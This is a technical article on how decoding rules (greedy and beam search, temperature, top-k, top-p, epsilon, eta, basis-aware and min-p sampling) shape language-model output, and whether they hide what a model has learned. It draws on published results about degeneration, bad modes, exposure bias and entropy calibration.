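# Decoding heuristics and learned generation policies: does the decoding rule hide what a language model has learned?

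## What does a language model learn, and what does the decoding rule add?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, coding assistants and machine translators, takes a text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. To generate text, a system also needs a decoding rule, which picks one continuation, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The simplest rule picks at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Designers have often preferred rules that first change the probabilities or discard some of the options, because text sampled directly from the model tended to drift into nonsense and the most probable text tended to repeat itself. These hand-designed rules are called decoding heuristics, and well-known examples include top-k sampling, top-p sampling and contrastive search.

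Generated text reflects both the model and the decoding rule, and readers usually cannot tell from the text alone which of them is responsible for a given feature. Since at least 2019, researchers studying text generation have therefore worried that decoding heuristics mask what the model has learned. Assessing that worry requires a fairly exact account of what a model learns and what each rule does to it.

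### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. For a given context the network computes one score per token, the logit $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

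$$p_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, or model distribution for short, which gives each token's probability before any decoding rule changes it. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability in every context, even where it would be absurd.

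The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P_\theta(\text{text})=p_\theta(w_1)\times p_\theta(w_2\mid w_1)\times p_\theta(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots\times p_\theta(w_T\mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

An end marker also counts as a token, so that texts can finish. Multiplying next-token probabilities is more or less the only practical way to assign a probability to a whole text. With a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, Aboulalaâ calculates that there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list a probability for each. A model needs only a hundred next-token distributions to compute the probability of any one of them.

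### What maximum-likelihood training fits

The basic training method shows the model a large body of text and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This is maximum-likelihood training. There is an equivalent description which makes it easier to see what sort of errors the method tolerates. Treat the $N$ training texts as a distribution $\hat P$ that gives each of them weight $1/N$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from it:

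$$D(\hat P\,\|\,P_\theta)=\sum_x \hat P(x)\log\frac{\hat P(x)}{P_\theta(x)}=-H(\hat P)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x^{(i)})$$

The entropy $H(\hat P)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other term is minus the average log-probability of the training texts, so the $\theta$ that minimizes the divergence is the one that makes the data most probable. Researchers call this the forward KL divergence because the data distribution comes first and supplies the weights in the average.

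The direction of the divergence determines which errors it penalizes most. Suppose that a token follows a certain context 4% of the time in the data, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.01%, with the other tokens in their right proportions. The divergence at that point is about 0.20 (in natural-log units), and it grows without limit as the model's probability for the token approaches zero. If the model instead gives 4% of its probability to a token that never occurs there, the divergence is only about 0.04. Leaving out a real token is thus penalized about five times as heavily as including a spurious one of the same size. The penalty for the spurious token is indirect, because probabilities must sum to one and whatever goes to absent tokens is taken from the present ones. Aboulalaâ's description of this error as carrying no penalty at all is therefore slightly too strong. The asymmetry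 is usually called "mass-covering". The reverse divergence, $D(P_\theta\,\|\,\hat P)$, weights errors by what the model would produce, so it penalizes spurious text most heavily.

We train a model instead of using $\hat P$ directly because $\hat P$ gives probability zero to any text outside the collection, so it could only reproduce texts already there. A network treats similar contexts similarly, so it spreads probability to texts that nobody has written yet, some good and some not. Since the target is a record of what people write, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is true, well written, or even grammatical.

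### From probabilities to words

In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of six tokens assigns these probabilities to the next token after "The soup was": "hot" 0.40, "good" 0.25, "cold" 0.15, "thin" 0.10, "salty" 0.06 and "green" 0.04.

Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws the next token from these probabilities unchanged. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. "Hot" has the longest piece, but most darts land elsewhere. Drawing every token this way produces each whole text with exactly the probability given by the product formula. No other rule in common use does this.

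Greedy search throws no dart and takes the most probable token:

$$w_t=\arg\max_{v}\; p_\theta(v \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding always outputs "hot", and in principle it always produces the same text for the same prompt. This text is not representative of the model's distribution. If every position had the same probabilities as the soup example, plain sampling would reproduce ten consecutive greedy choices about once in 9,500 attempts.

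Greedy search does not reliably find the most probable text either. Say that the best token after "hot" has probability 0.30 and the best token after "good" has 0.90. The greedy path is then worth 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, while the path through "good" is worth 0.225. Beam search catches cases like this by carrying several unfinished texts along at once. It extends each of its $B$ texts by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, keeps the $B$ best results and repeats. With $B=2$ it would find the path through "good". An exact search is out of reach, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There is also a bias to correct: each further token adds a negative term to the sum, so longer texts score worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which divides by a power of the length:

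$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{T^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),\qquad 0.6\le\alpha\le 1$$

Temperature keeps the random draw but reshapes the distribution first. It divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax, which comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{p_\theta(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p_\theta(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

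A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the formula squares them, so "hot" rises to 0.61 and "green" falls from 0.04 to 0.006. At 2 it takes their square roots, so "hot" falls to 0.28 and "green" rises to 0.09. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy search, and as $\tau$ grows large, all tokens become equally likely.

Truncation works differently. It sets the probability of some tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that they again add up to one. If $A$ is the set of tokens that survive,

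$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p_\theta(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p_\theta(u)}\ \text{ for } v\in A,\qquad \tilde p(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

In top-k sampling, $A$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k=3$, these are "hot", "good" and "cold". Their probabilities sum to 0.80, and dividing by that total gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, and gave the name "degeneration" to the collapse of generated text into blandness, incoherence or repetition. In top-p sampling, $A$ is the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. With $p=0.85$, the first three tokens sum to only 0.80, so $A$ also includes "thin", which brings the total to 0.90.

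| Token | Plain sampling | Greedy search | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| good | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| thin | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.11 |
| salty | 0.06 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.04 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are the most important entries in the table. In a thousand such positions, plain sampling would produce "green" about forty times and temperature 0.5 about six times, while top-k and top-p would never produce it. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long passage becomes impossible if even one of its tokens is outside the set that top-k or top-p keeps at that position. A low temperature makes the same passage much rarer, perhaps too rare for anyone to see in practice, but still possible.

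Unlike top-k, top-p keeps more or fewer tokens depending on the shape of the distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92. Top-p with $p=0.85$ then keeps only "Paris", whereas top-k with $k=3$ also keeps two poor continuations. When many next words are plausible, a fixed $k$ cuts reasonable candidates. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p (nucleus) sampling to avoid both problems.

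Real systems often combine these rules, and the order can then affect which tokens are kept. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so the top-k set stays the same at any temperature, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes. Temperature does change the probabilities, however, so top-p can remove more tokens than its value suggests when a low temperature is applied first. In the soup example, a temperature of 0.5 gives "hot" and "good" a combined probability of 0.855, so top-p with $p=0.85$ then keeps only those two tokens, whereas it keeps four if it is applied before temperature.

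Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, object to calling decoding rules "heuristics". They describe decoding as choosing a distribution $q$ over tokens and then drawing from it, and derive the familiar rules from one problem: maximise the expected score of a token under $q$, minus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the shape of $q$, with an optional limit on which tokens may be used. With $\lambda=0$, the solution puts all its mass on the top token, which is greedy search. If the penalty is negative entropy, the solution is temperature sampling with $\tau=\lambda$. The derivation is correct and useful for inventing new rules, but people still have to choose the penalty and $\lambda$, and "heuristic" here refers to that choice.

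### One generation policy

None of these rules changes $\theta$. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". But the rule does change which texts can appear and how often, and the output is all a user sees. The term generation policy here means the model together with its decoding rule. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) define a text generator as this pair in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for verifying language models, similarly treats decoding settings as part of the "effective distribution" that a probability bound describes.

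A sampling rule is a function $\alpha$ that takes one next-token distribution and returns another. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) define it this way in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* and note that applying it to a language model gives another language model. The policy's probability for a text is then given by the same product formula, with $\alpha(p_\theta)$ in place of $p_\theta$ at each step. In plain sampling, $\alpha$ leaves the distribution unchanged.

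Researchers can easily be wrong about which policy they are running. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that a software library's default settings can add truncation to whatever parameter a researcher has set, so an experiment labelled "temperature 1.0" may not be plain sampling. Outsiders know even less about the settings of commercial models. Aboulalaâ describes temperature plus top-p as the norm in conversational systems in 2026. DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 and a $p$ of 0.95, while the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings their apps use.

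Some developers have also begun to take the decoding controls away from users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. For an earlier model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset, top-p to be at least 0.99 or unset, and top-k to be unset. Customers there can use only something very close to plain sampling.

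The model half of the policy can change too. Developers rarely release a model straight from maximum-likelihood training. They add post-training, an umbrella term for instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers), preference training (on people's judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common form of the objective maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the model near its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a request $x$ and a complete answer $y$, the ideal solution is

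$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. Like temperature, the formula reweights answers and makes none of them strictly impossible, but its weights come from a reward that somebody chose, while temperature uses only the model's own probabilities. So after post-training, the model distribution is no longer simply an estimate of how people write. The result is a learned generation policy when the training works on text that the model generates and so shapes behaviour that a decoding rule would otherwise impose.

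### The data as a standard, and human ratings as another

Critics of decoding heuristics often compare the output with what one would expect from the training data. Strictly, this means matching the data distribution. If "salty" follows "The soup was" 6% of the time in the data, a matching generator writes "salty" 6% of the time. It also writes typos, clichés and falsehoods at the rates found in the data. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) state that the goal of language modelling is for samples from the model to be similar to samples from the distribution that produced the human text.

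Producing text that people rate highly is a different goal from matching the distribution of human text. Raters usually judge one passage at a time, so they can't see how often a system produces it. A generator that answered every request for a story with the same excellent story could get top ratings without matching the distribution of human stories. Meister and colleagues also argue for caring more about quality on practical grounds, because one bad output can leave a lasting poor impression, while a sentence that the system can never produce may go unnoticed.

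The question involves three distributions, those of the data, the model and the policy. Plain sampling makes the policy's distribution equal to the model's, but the model's may differ from the data's. A decoding rule that departs from the model's distribution may therefore bring the output closer to human text or take it further away, and only a comparison with human text can show which.

### Three claims about masking

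"Decoding masks what the model learned" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

The decoding rule can hide errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose people never describe soup as green, so the model's probability of 0.04 for "green" is a mistake. Top-k with $k=3$ never selects the word because it is not among the three most likely, and the output makes the model look better than it is. Welleck and colleagues criticized top-k and nucleus sampling as after-the-fact fixes that leave the model's poor token probabilities unchanged. Defenders of truncation can accept that description. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, lecture notes on text generation, explains truncation rules as different assumptions about what is wrong with the learned distribution, and adds that a better model estimate needs less fixing afterwards.

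The rule can also remove continuations that the model had learned correctly. Some soup, such as pea soup, is green, so a probability of 4% may be about right. In that case, the same cut deletes something true of human writing. Meister and colleagues note that the model loses its ability to produce certain strings. Garcés Arias and colleagues measure this loss with an exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human-written text that a rule would have made impossible. The probability of 0.04 alone doesn't show whether the cut removed an error or a piece of knowledge. That depends on how people write, and may differ between contexts.

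The remaining sense concerns abilities and tendencies, which show up in whole outputs, such as a solved problem, a passage recited from the training text or a harmful reply. The claim is that a model can have an ability or a tendency that one decoding rule brings out and another conceals. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) made an early version of this claim when it credited its rule with eliciting the "intrinsic knowledge" of language models. More recently, Ji and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the MATH500 problems at a temperature of 0.9. With the same parameters, it scored 53.0% with ordinary sampling, 56.2% with top-k and 71.6% with their own rule, Best-of-K. For tendencies, the concern is mostly about rare outputs. A reply that has one chance in a thousand under plain sampling will turn up now and then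 in a service with millions of users, but a tester who uses greedy search will see it only if it is the greedy answer.

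## Why does a model's own text go wrong, and what does each repair assume?

Researchers have explained the loops in the most probable text and the nonsense in plain samples in several ways, and most decoding heuristics assume one of these explanations. A rule may work even if its explanation is wrong, but the explanation determines which tokens the rule cuts, and so what it might hide.

### Repetition and incoherence in GPT-2

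Holtzman and colleagues documented both failures in GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They gave the model the openings of web documents from outside its training set (at most 40 tokens each) and let it continue until it produced an end marker or reached 200 tokens. They collected 5,000 passages for each decoding rule and compared them with human text.

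One of their measures was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under the model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model gave the tokens of the text a geometric average probability of about one in twelve. Another measure was the share of passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row.

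| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 texts at once | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. Beam search looped less often, but mostly because wider beams gave shorter texts. With 64 or more texts in the beam, the top-ranked continuation was to stop immediately. Loops arise partly because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues found this for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so once a repeated phrase ranks first, the search keeps repeating it.

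A more thorough search for high-probability text probably wouldn't fix beam search's output. Measured by perplexity, human text is much less probable than the text beam search already finds, so searching harder would move the output further from human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap in probability is a permanent feature of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and every informative word is somewhat unexpected.

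Plain sampling almost never looped, and its word frequencies followed about the same curve as those of human text, but the passages became incoherent. For example, one continuation of a news item about stranded whales introduced the "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.

Plain sampling's failure is better evidence about the model than greedy search's. Greedy search picks probable tokens by design, so its low perplexity reflects the rule as much as the model. Plain sampling draws tokens from the model's distribution without changing it. If that distribution matched the distribution of human text, plain samples and human text would have the same perplexity on average. The gap between 22.73 for plain samples and 12.38 for human text therefore points to errors in the model's probabilities that truncation can hide.

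### The most probable text can be unrepresentative

Searching for the most probable text can go wrong even when the probabilities are correct, as a biased coin shows. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet the probability of that sequence is only about $6.5\times10^{-23}$, and a typical sequence has roughly 60 heads. Statisticians call the most probable outcome the mode. When there are many possible outcomes, the mode may have almost none of the total probability and look nothing like a typical outcome.

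Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made this argument about machine translation, where beam search was standard. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each test sentence. On sentences resembling the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered on average 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. On Sinhala and Nepali text from other domains, they covered less than 1%, and the beam search output appeared among the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences.

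Earlier work had found that a translation model's most probable output is often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz found that the empty string was rare when they sampled from the model, and where it appeared at all, it made up about one in a thousand samples. The samples also resembled the reference translations in length and word statistics, whereas beam search outputs were usually too short and differed more from the training data. Eikema and Aziz concluded that critics had blamed the models for faults that were at least partly due to the decoding rule.

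A single plain sample is still not a good translation. On METEOR, an automatic score of overlap with a human translation, plain samples averaged 25.9 on text like the training data and beam search 29.4. The repair that Eikema and Aziz propose is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}$ and outputs the one most similar on average to all of them:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}\}}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(y^{(s)},h\big)$$

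Here $u$ is a similarity score, which in their experiments is METEOR. An empty or garbled sample resembles few of the others, so the rule doesn't choose it. With 30 samples the rule scored 30.2, slightly ahead of beam search, although using METEOR both to choose outputs and to grade them probably inflates its score. The rule assumes that the model is right on average even if no single output stands out. Beam search in translation tends to get worse as the search gets more thorough. In a later paper, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz found no equivalent problem for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

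Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give another explanation for bad modes in *MAP's not dead yet*. They show that a trace of bad data is enough to cause them, even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten equally common junk texts instead. Each good abstract then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each junk text has probability $\varepsilon/10$. The junk texts become the most probable outputs once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $7.9\times10^{-30}$, because the good abstracts divide their probability among so many. If the task has only 20 good answers, as with a short sentence to translate, junk must exceed a third of the data to have the same effect.

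This predicts empty modes mainly for open-ended requests, which roughly matches what Yoshida and colleagues found. They used exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the empty string was the most probable response to 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The exceptions were mostly factual questions with one answer. They also searched a translation model and a story model for the most probable text of a fixed length, and the results were nearly always fluent when that length was great enough. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but it also examines what causes bad modes and how to keep using search despite them.

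Scattered errors have the reverse effect. If a model perfectly matches a distribution of 100-word stories in which each word independently has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, a plain sample contains ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (Yoshida and colleagues give $10^{-100}$ for this chance, but that is the probability that every word is misspelt.) The mode has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Truncation and low temperature work well against such errors because each misspelling is individually improbable, but they don't help when the mode itself is a junk text.

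### How small errors compound

Incoherence in plain samples does not require a bad model at any single step. Say that the model puts only 0.001 of its probability on tokens that make no sense in the context. The chance of drawing at least one of them in a 200-token passage is

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18$$

The chance of at least one bad token in a 1,000-token passage is 63%. The average is only one bad token per thousand, so the damage would be slight if bad tokens did not affect the text that follows.

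A bad token becomes part of the context for everything after it. During maximum-likelihood training, every context comes from human text, so the model gets little training in continuing a passage that has just gone wrong. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. As an invented example, suppose the first nonsensical token raises the risk at each later step from 0.001 to 0.01. The expected number of bad tokens then rises from 0.2 to about 0.37 in a 200-token passage, and from 1 to about 4.3 in a 1,000-token passage. The problem gets worse with length because more tokens follow the first error.

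Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, demonstrated an extreme case. They trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words, on 10,000 documents, then mixed in a little uniform probability so that no word was impossible. The model generated locally sensible text until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The next four-word context had never occurred in training either, so the model could draw only from the uniform part, and the output became a string of unrelated words. Neural networks should degrade more gently, since they can treat an unfamiliar context like a similar familiar one.

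*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the drift in neural models. It tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H=-\sum_v p_\theta(v)\log p_\theta(v)$$

which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. For a model with the right distribution, the average entropy during generation would stay level. In GPT-2 and an older kind of network it rose as the text got longer.

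Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether the problem persists in larger models. They compared the entropy of a model's plain samples with its log loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta$ on human text. The two should be equal, but in Holtzman's GPT-2 figures they differ by about 0.6 per token (the logarithm of 22.73/12.38). They tested four families of models without post-training, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 examples per dataset for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated text rose.

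Scale helped surprisingly little. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model 100 times larger would have a gap about 20% smaller on prose and 75% smaller on code. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap on prose shrank faster, with an exponent of about −0.13, but more than half of it would still remain after a hundredfold increase in size.

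Their explanation is that there are always more rare things to learn. In a simplified model, generation derails whenever it produces a token that occurred exactly once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training tokens the chance of this at each step falls as

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For the prose datasets, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but Cao and colleagues say that three datasets are too few to establish the link.

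Translation again looks different. Eikema and Aziz point out that studies of exposure bias in translation had examined only search outputs. Their own plain samples matched human translations fairly well. Translations are short, and the model can use the source sentence at every step, which probably leaves less room to drift.

Truncation tries to prevent compounding error by excluding the improbable tokens that might start it. It assumes that a token's current probability indicates how much trouble it will cause later. That assumption can fail in either direction; for example, an unusual word may lead to sensible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a better method exists in principle. It adjusts each candidate token's probability according to the expected entropy of what would follow, which calibrates the entropy of generated text without raising log loss on human text. But the proof assumes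 access to an accurate predictor of future entropy, and they regard the procedure as impractical.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Which improbable tokens are errors? Hewitt and colleagues answer by treating the model distribution as a mixture:

$$p_\theta(v)=\lambda\,p^*(v)+(1-\lambda)\,q(v)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution, which human text follows in this context, and $q$ is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Maximum-likelihood training penalises a model most heavily for giving almost no probability to a token that occurs, so spreading a little probability over every token avoids a large loss and adds only a small one. This is useful for scoring text, but a sampler will sometimes draw a token from $q$. Truncation is then a guess about which tokens have $p^*(v)>0$.

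A token that never occurs in this context gets all its probability from $q$. If $q$ gives no token more than $c/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is close to 1, such a token satisfies

$$p_\theta(v)\le (1-\lambda)\,\frac{c}{V}$$

Any token whose probability is above this bound must be genuine, so Hewitt and colleagues propose epsilon-sampling, which keeps every token with $p_\theta(v)>\epsilon$ for a fixed small $\epsilon$.

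The mixture determines the form of the rule but not the values used in practice. With $\lambda=0.8$, $c=1$ and 50,000 tokens, the bound is 0.000004. The values of $\epsilon$ that worked best in tuning on GPT-2 were between 0.0003 and 0.0009, which is 75 to 225 times the bound. This gap means that real errors are much less evenly spread than the account supposes, or that the tuned rule also cuts many genuine tokens, and both seem likely.

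A fixed threshold also fails when many continuations are reasonable. After the single word "The", top-p sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand candidates. Ten thousand equally likely words would have a probability of 0.0001 each, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0003 would reject them all. Hewitt and colleagues therefore assume that the smoothing part shrinks as the entropy $H$ of the distribution grows. Specifically, they let $1-\lambda$ be at most $V\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}/c$. Substituting this into the bound cancels $V$ and $c$ and leaves $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}$. Eta-sampling keeps the tokens above the lower of the two limits:

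$$p_\theta(v)>\eta,\qquad \eta=\min\!\big(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\;e^{-H}\big)$$

The quantity $e^{H}$ is the number of equally likely options that would have entropy $H$. With $\epsilon=0.0009$, the threshold stays at 0.0009 until there are about 33 such options, then falls, reaching about 0.00003 at 1,100 options. The theory refers to the entropy of human text, which nobody knows, so the rule uses the model's entropy instead. Hewitt and colleagues say their "most tenuous assumption" is probably that high-entropy distributions are better estimated.

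If the mixture account is roughly right, top-p sampling makes a clear mistake when it discards a token with a probability of nearly $1-p$ just because more probable tokens have already filled the quota. For example, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p with $p=0.95$ rules out any word other than "Trump". The remaining 4% is far more than near-uniform smoothing could put on one word.

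When the model is confident, top-p removes so many tokens that it can also cause the repetition sampling is supposed to avoid. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, copied the last three tokens of each five more times, and checked whether the model stopped repeating them. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of completions with top-p, compared with 23% with epsilon-sampling and 26% with eta-sampling. Top-p may do better than the other two on factual prompts. After a list of countries and capitals, it left only the correct next capital, while the others also allowed wrong continuations.

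### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, removed the assumption about uniform smoothing and asked what a threshold can guarantee in general. They assume only that the model never understates a token's probability by more than a certain factor. For some $\delta$, every token satisfies

$$p_\theta(v)\ge e^{-\delta}\,p^*(v)$$

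The proof relies on the fact that both distributions sum to one. If the model overstates token $i$, it must understate the others by the same total amount, and the assumption limits how much it can take from them:

$$p_\theta(i)-p^*(i)=\sum_{k\ne i}\big(p^*(k)-p_\theta(k)\big)\le(1-e^{-\delta})\sum_{k\ne i}p^*(k)\le 1-e^{-\delta}$$

If a token's true probability $p^*(i)$ is zero, the model can assign it a probability of at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. A sampler that keeps only tokens above that level therefore never produces such a token.

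The guarantee is correct, but its condition is very strict. The threshold must be at least $1-e^{-\delta}$, the largest fraction by which the model understates any token's probability. A threshold of 0.0009 is therefore justified only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If the model sometimes gives a token only half its true probability, the threshold must be at least 0.5, and in many contexts no token passes. The proof covers the worst case, in which all the missing probability lands on one wrong token. In practice the errors are probably spread over many tokens, so much lower thresholds may work well, but the theorem does not show that they will. It explains how truncation could work, but does not establish that the usual settings meet the condition.

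Nonzero true probability is also a weak requirement, since even common typos meet it because people write them. And every threshold removes some tokens that people use.

### Errors that come from the output layer

A probability threshold cannot reject a bad token while keeping a good one that is less probable. A rule that does so needs information besides the probabilities, which Finlayson and colleagues found in the network's last layer. That layer multiplies a vector $s$, which summarises the context in $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, and the products are the logits. In GPT-2 XL, $d$ is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the model cannot set each logit independently. The logits of tokens with similar rows in $W$ tend to rise and fall together.

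This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. If we put the model's log-probabilities for every token in many contexts into a matrix, with one column per context, its rank is at most $d+1$, however good the training. If the true log-probabilities of human language form a matrix of higher rank, as many researchers suspect, some error is unavoidable. For instance, after "Taylor", GPT-2 gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is because the fragment's row in $W$ resembles the row for "Swift", which has a probability of 0.43.

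The same structure reveals something about the true distribution. Cross-entropy, the training loss, has the derivative $W^\top(p_\theta-p^*)$ with respect to $s$. If training has found the best $s$ for a context, the derivative is zero, and so

$$W^\top p_\theta=W^\top p^*$$

The true distribution must therefore satisfy this equation. To test a token $i$, the method looks for a distribution $p$ that satisfies the equation, has $p(i)=0$, and stays within the earlier limit $p(v)\le e^{\delta}p_\theta(v)$. If no such distribution exists, token $i$ must have nonzero true probability. Finlayson and colleagues call this method basis-aware threshold sampling, or BAT.

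In their example, the vocabulary has three tokens, $d=1$, $W^\top=(0.55,\,0.71,\,0.29)$, the model's probabilities are $(0.33,\,0.50,\,0.17)$, and $e^{\delta}=1.9$. The distribution $(0,\,0.70,\,0.30)$ meets all the conditions and gives the first token zero probability, so that token might be spurious and the rule rejects it. Every permissible distribution gives the third token a nonzero probability, so the rule keeps it, although the model rates it only about half as probable as the first. After "Taylor", the method likewise rejected "Sw" and kept " Hanson", which had a probability of 0.0017.

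The method assumes that training found the best $s$ for each context. One network has to serve all contexts, so the equation can hold only approximately. The full test is also slow, taking over a minute per token. A version with about 20 constraints, instead of one per entry of $s$, took about a second. Under some strict settings, no token passed. But adding constraints back brought the output closer to human text, which is some evidence that the bottleneck causes real errors.

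### Thresholds relative to the top token, and typical surprise

Min-p sampling sets its threshold relative to the most probable token. In Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, the rule keeps a token if

$$p_\theta(v)\ \ge\ p_{\text{base}}\times\max_u p_\theta(u)$$

with $p_{\text{base}}$ usually between 0.05 and 0.1. The height of the peak stands in for the model's reliability. In the soup example from the previous section, a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.02, and all six words survive. If one token has a probability of 0.98, the threshold is 0.049 and nothing else can pass.

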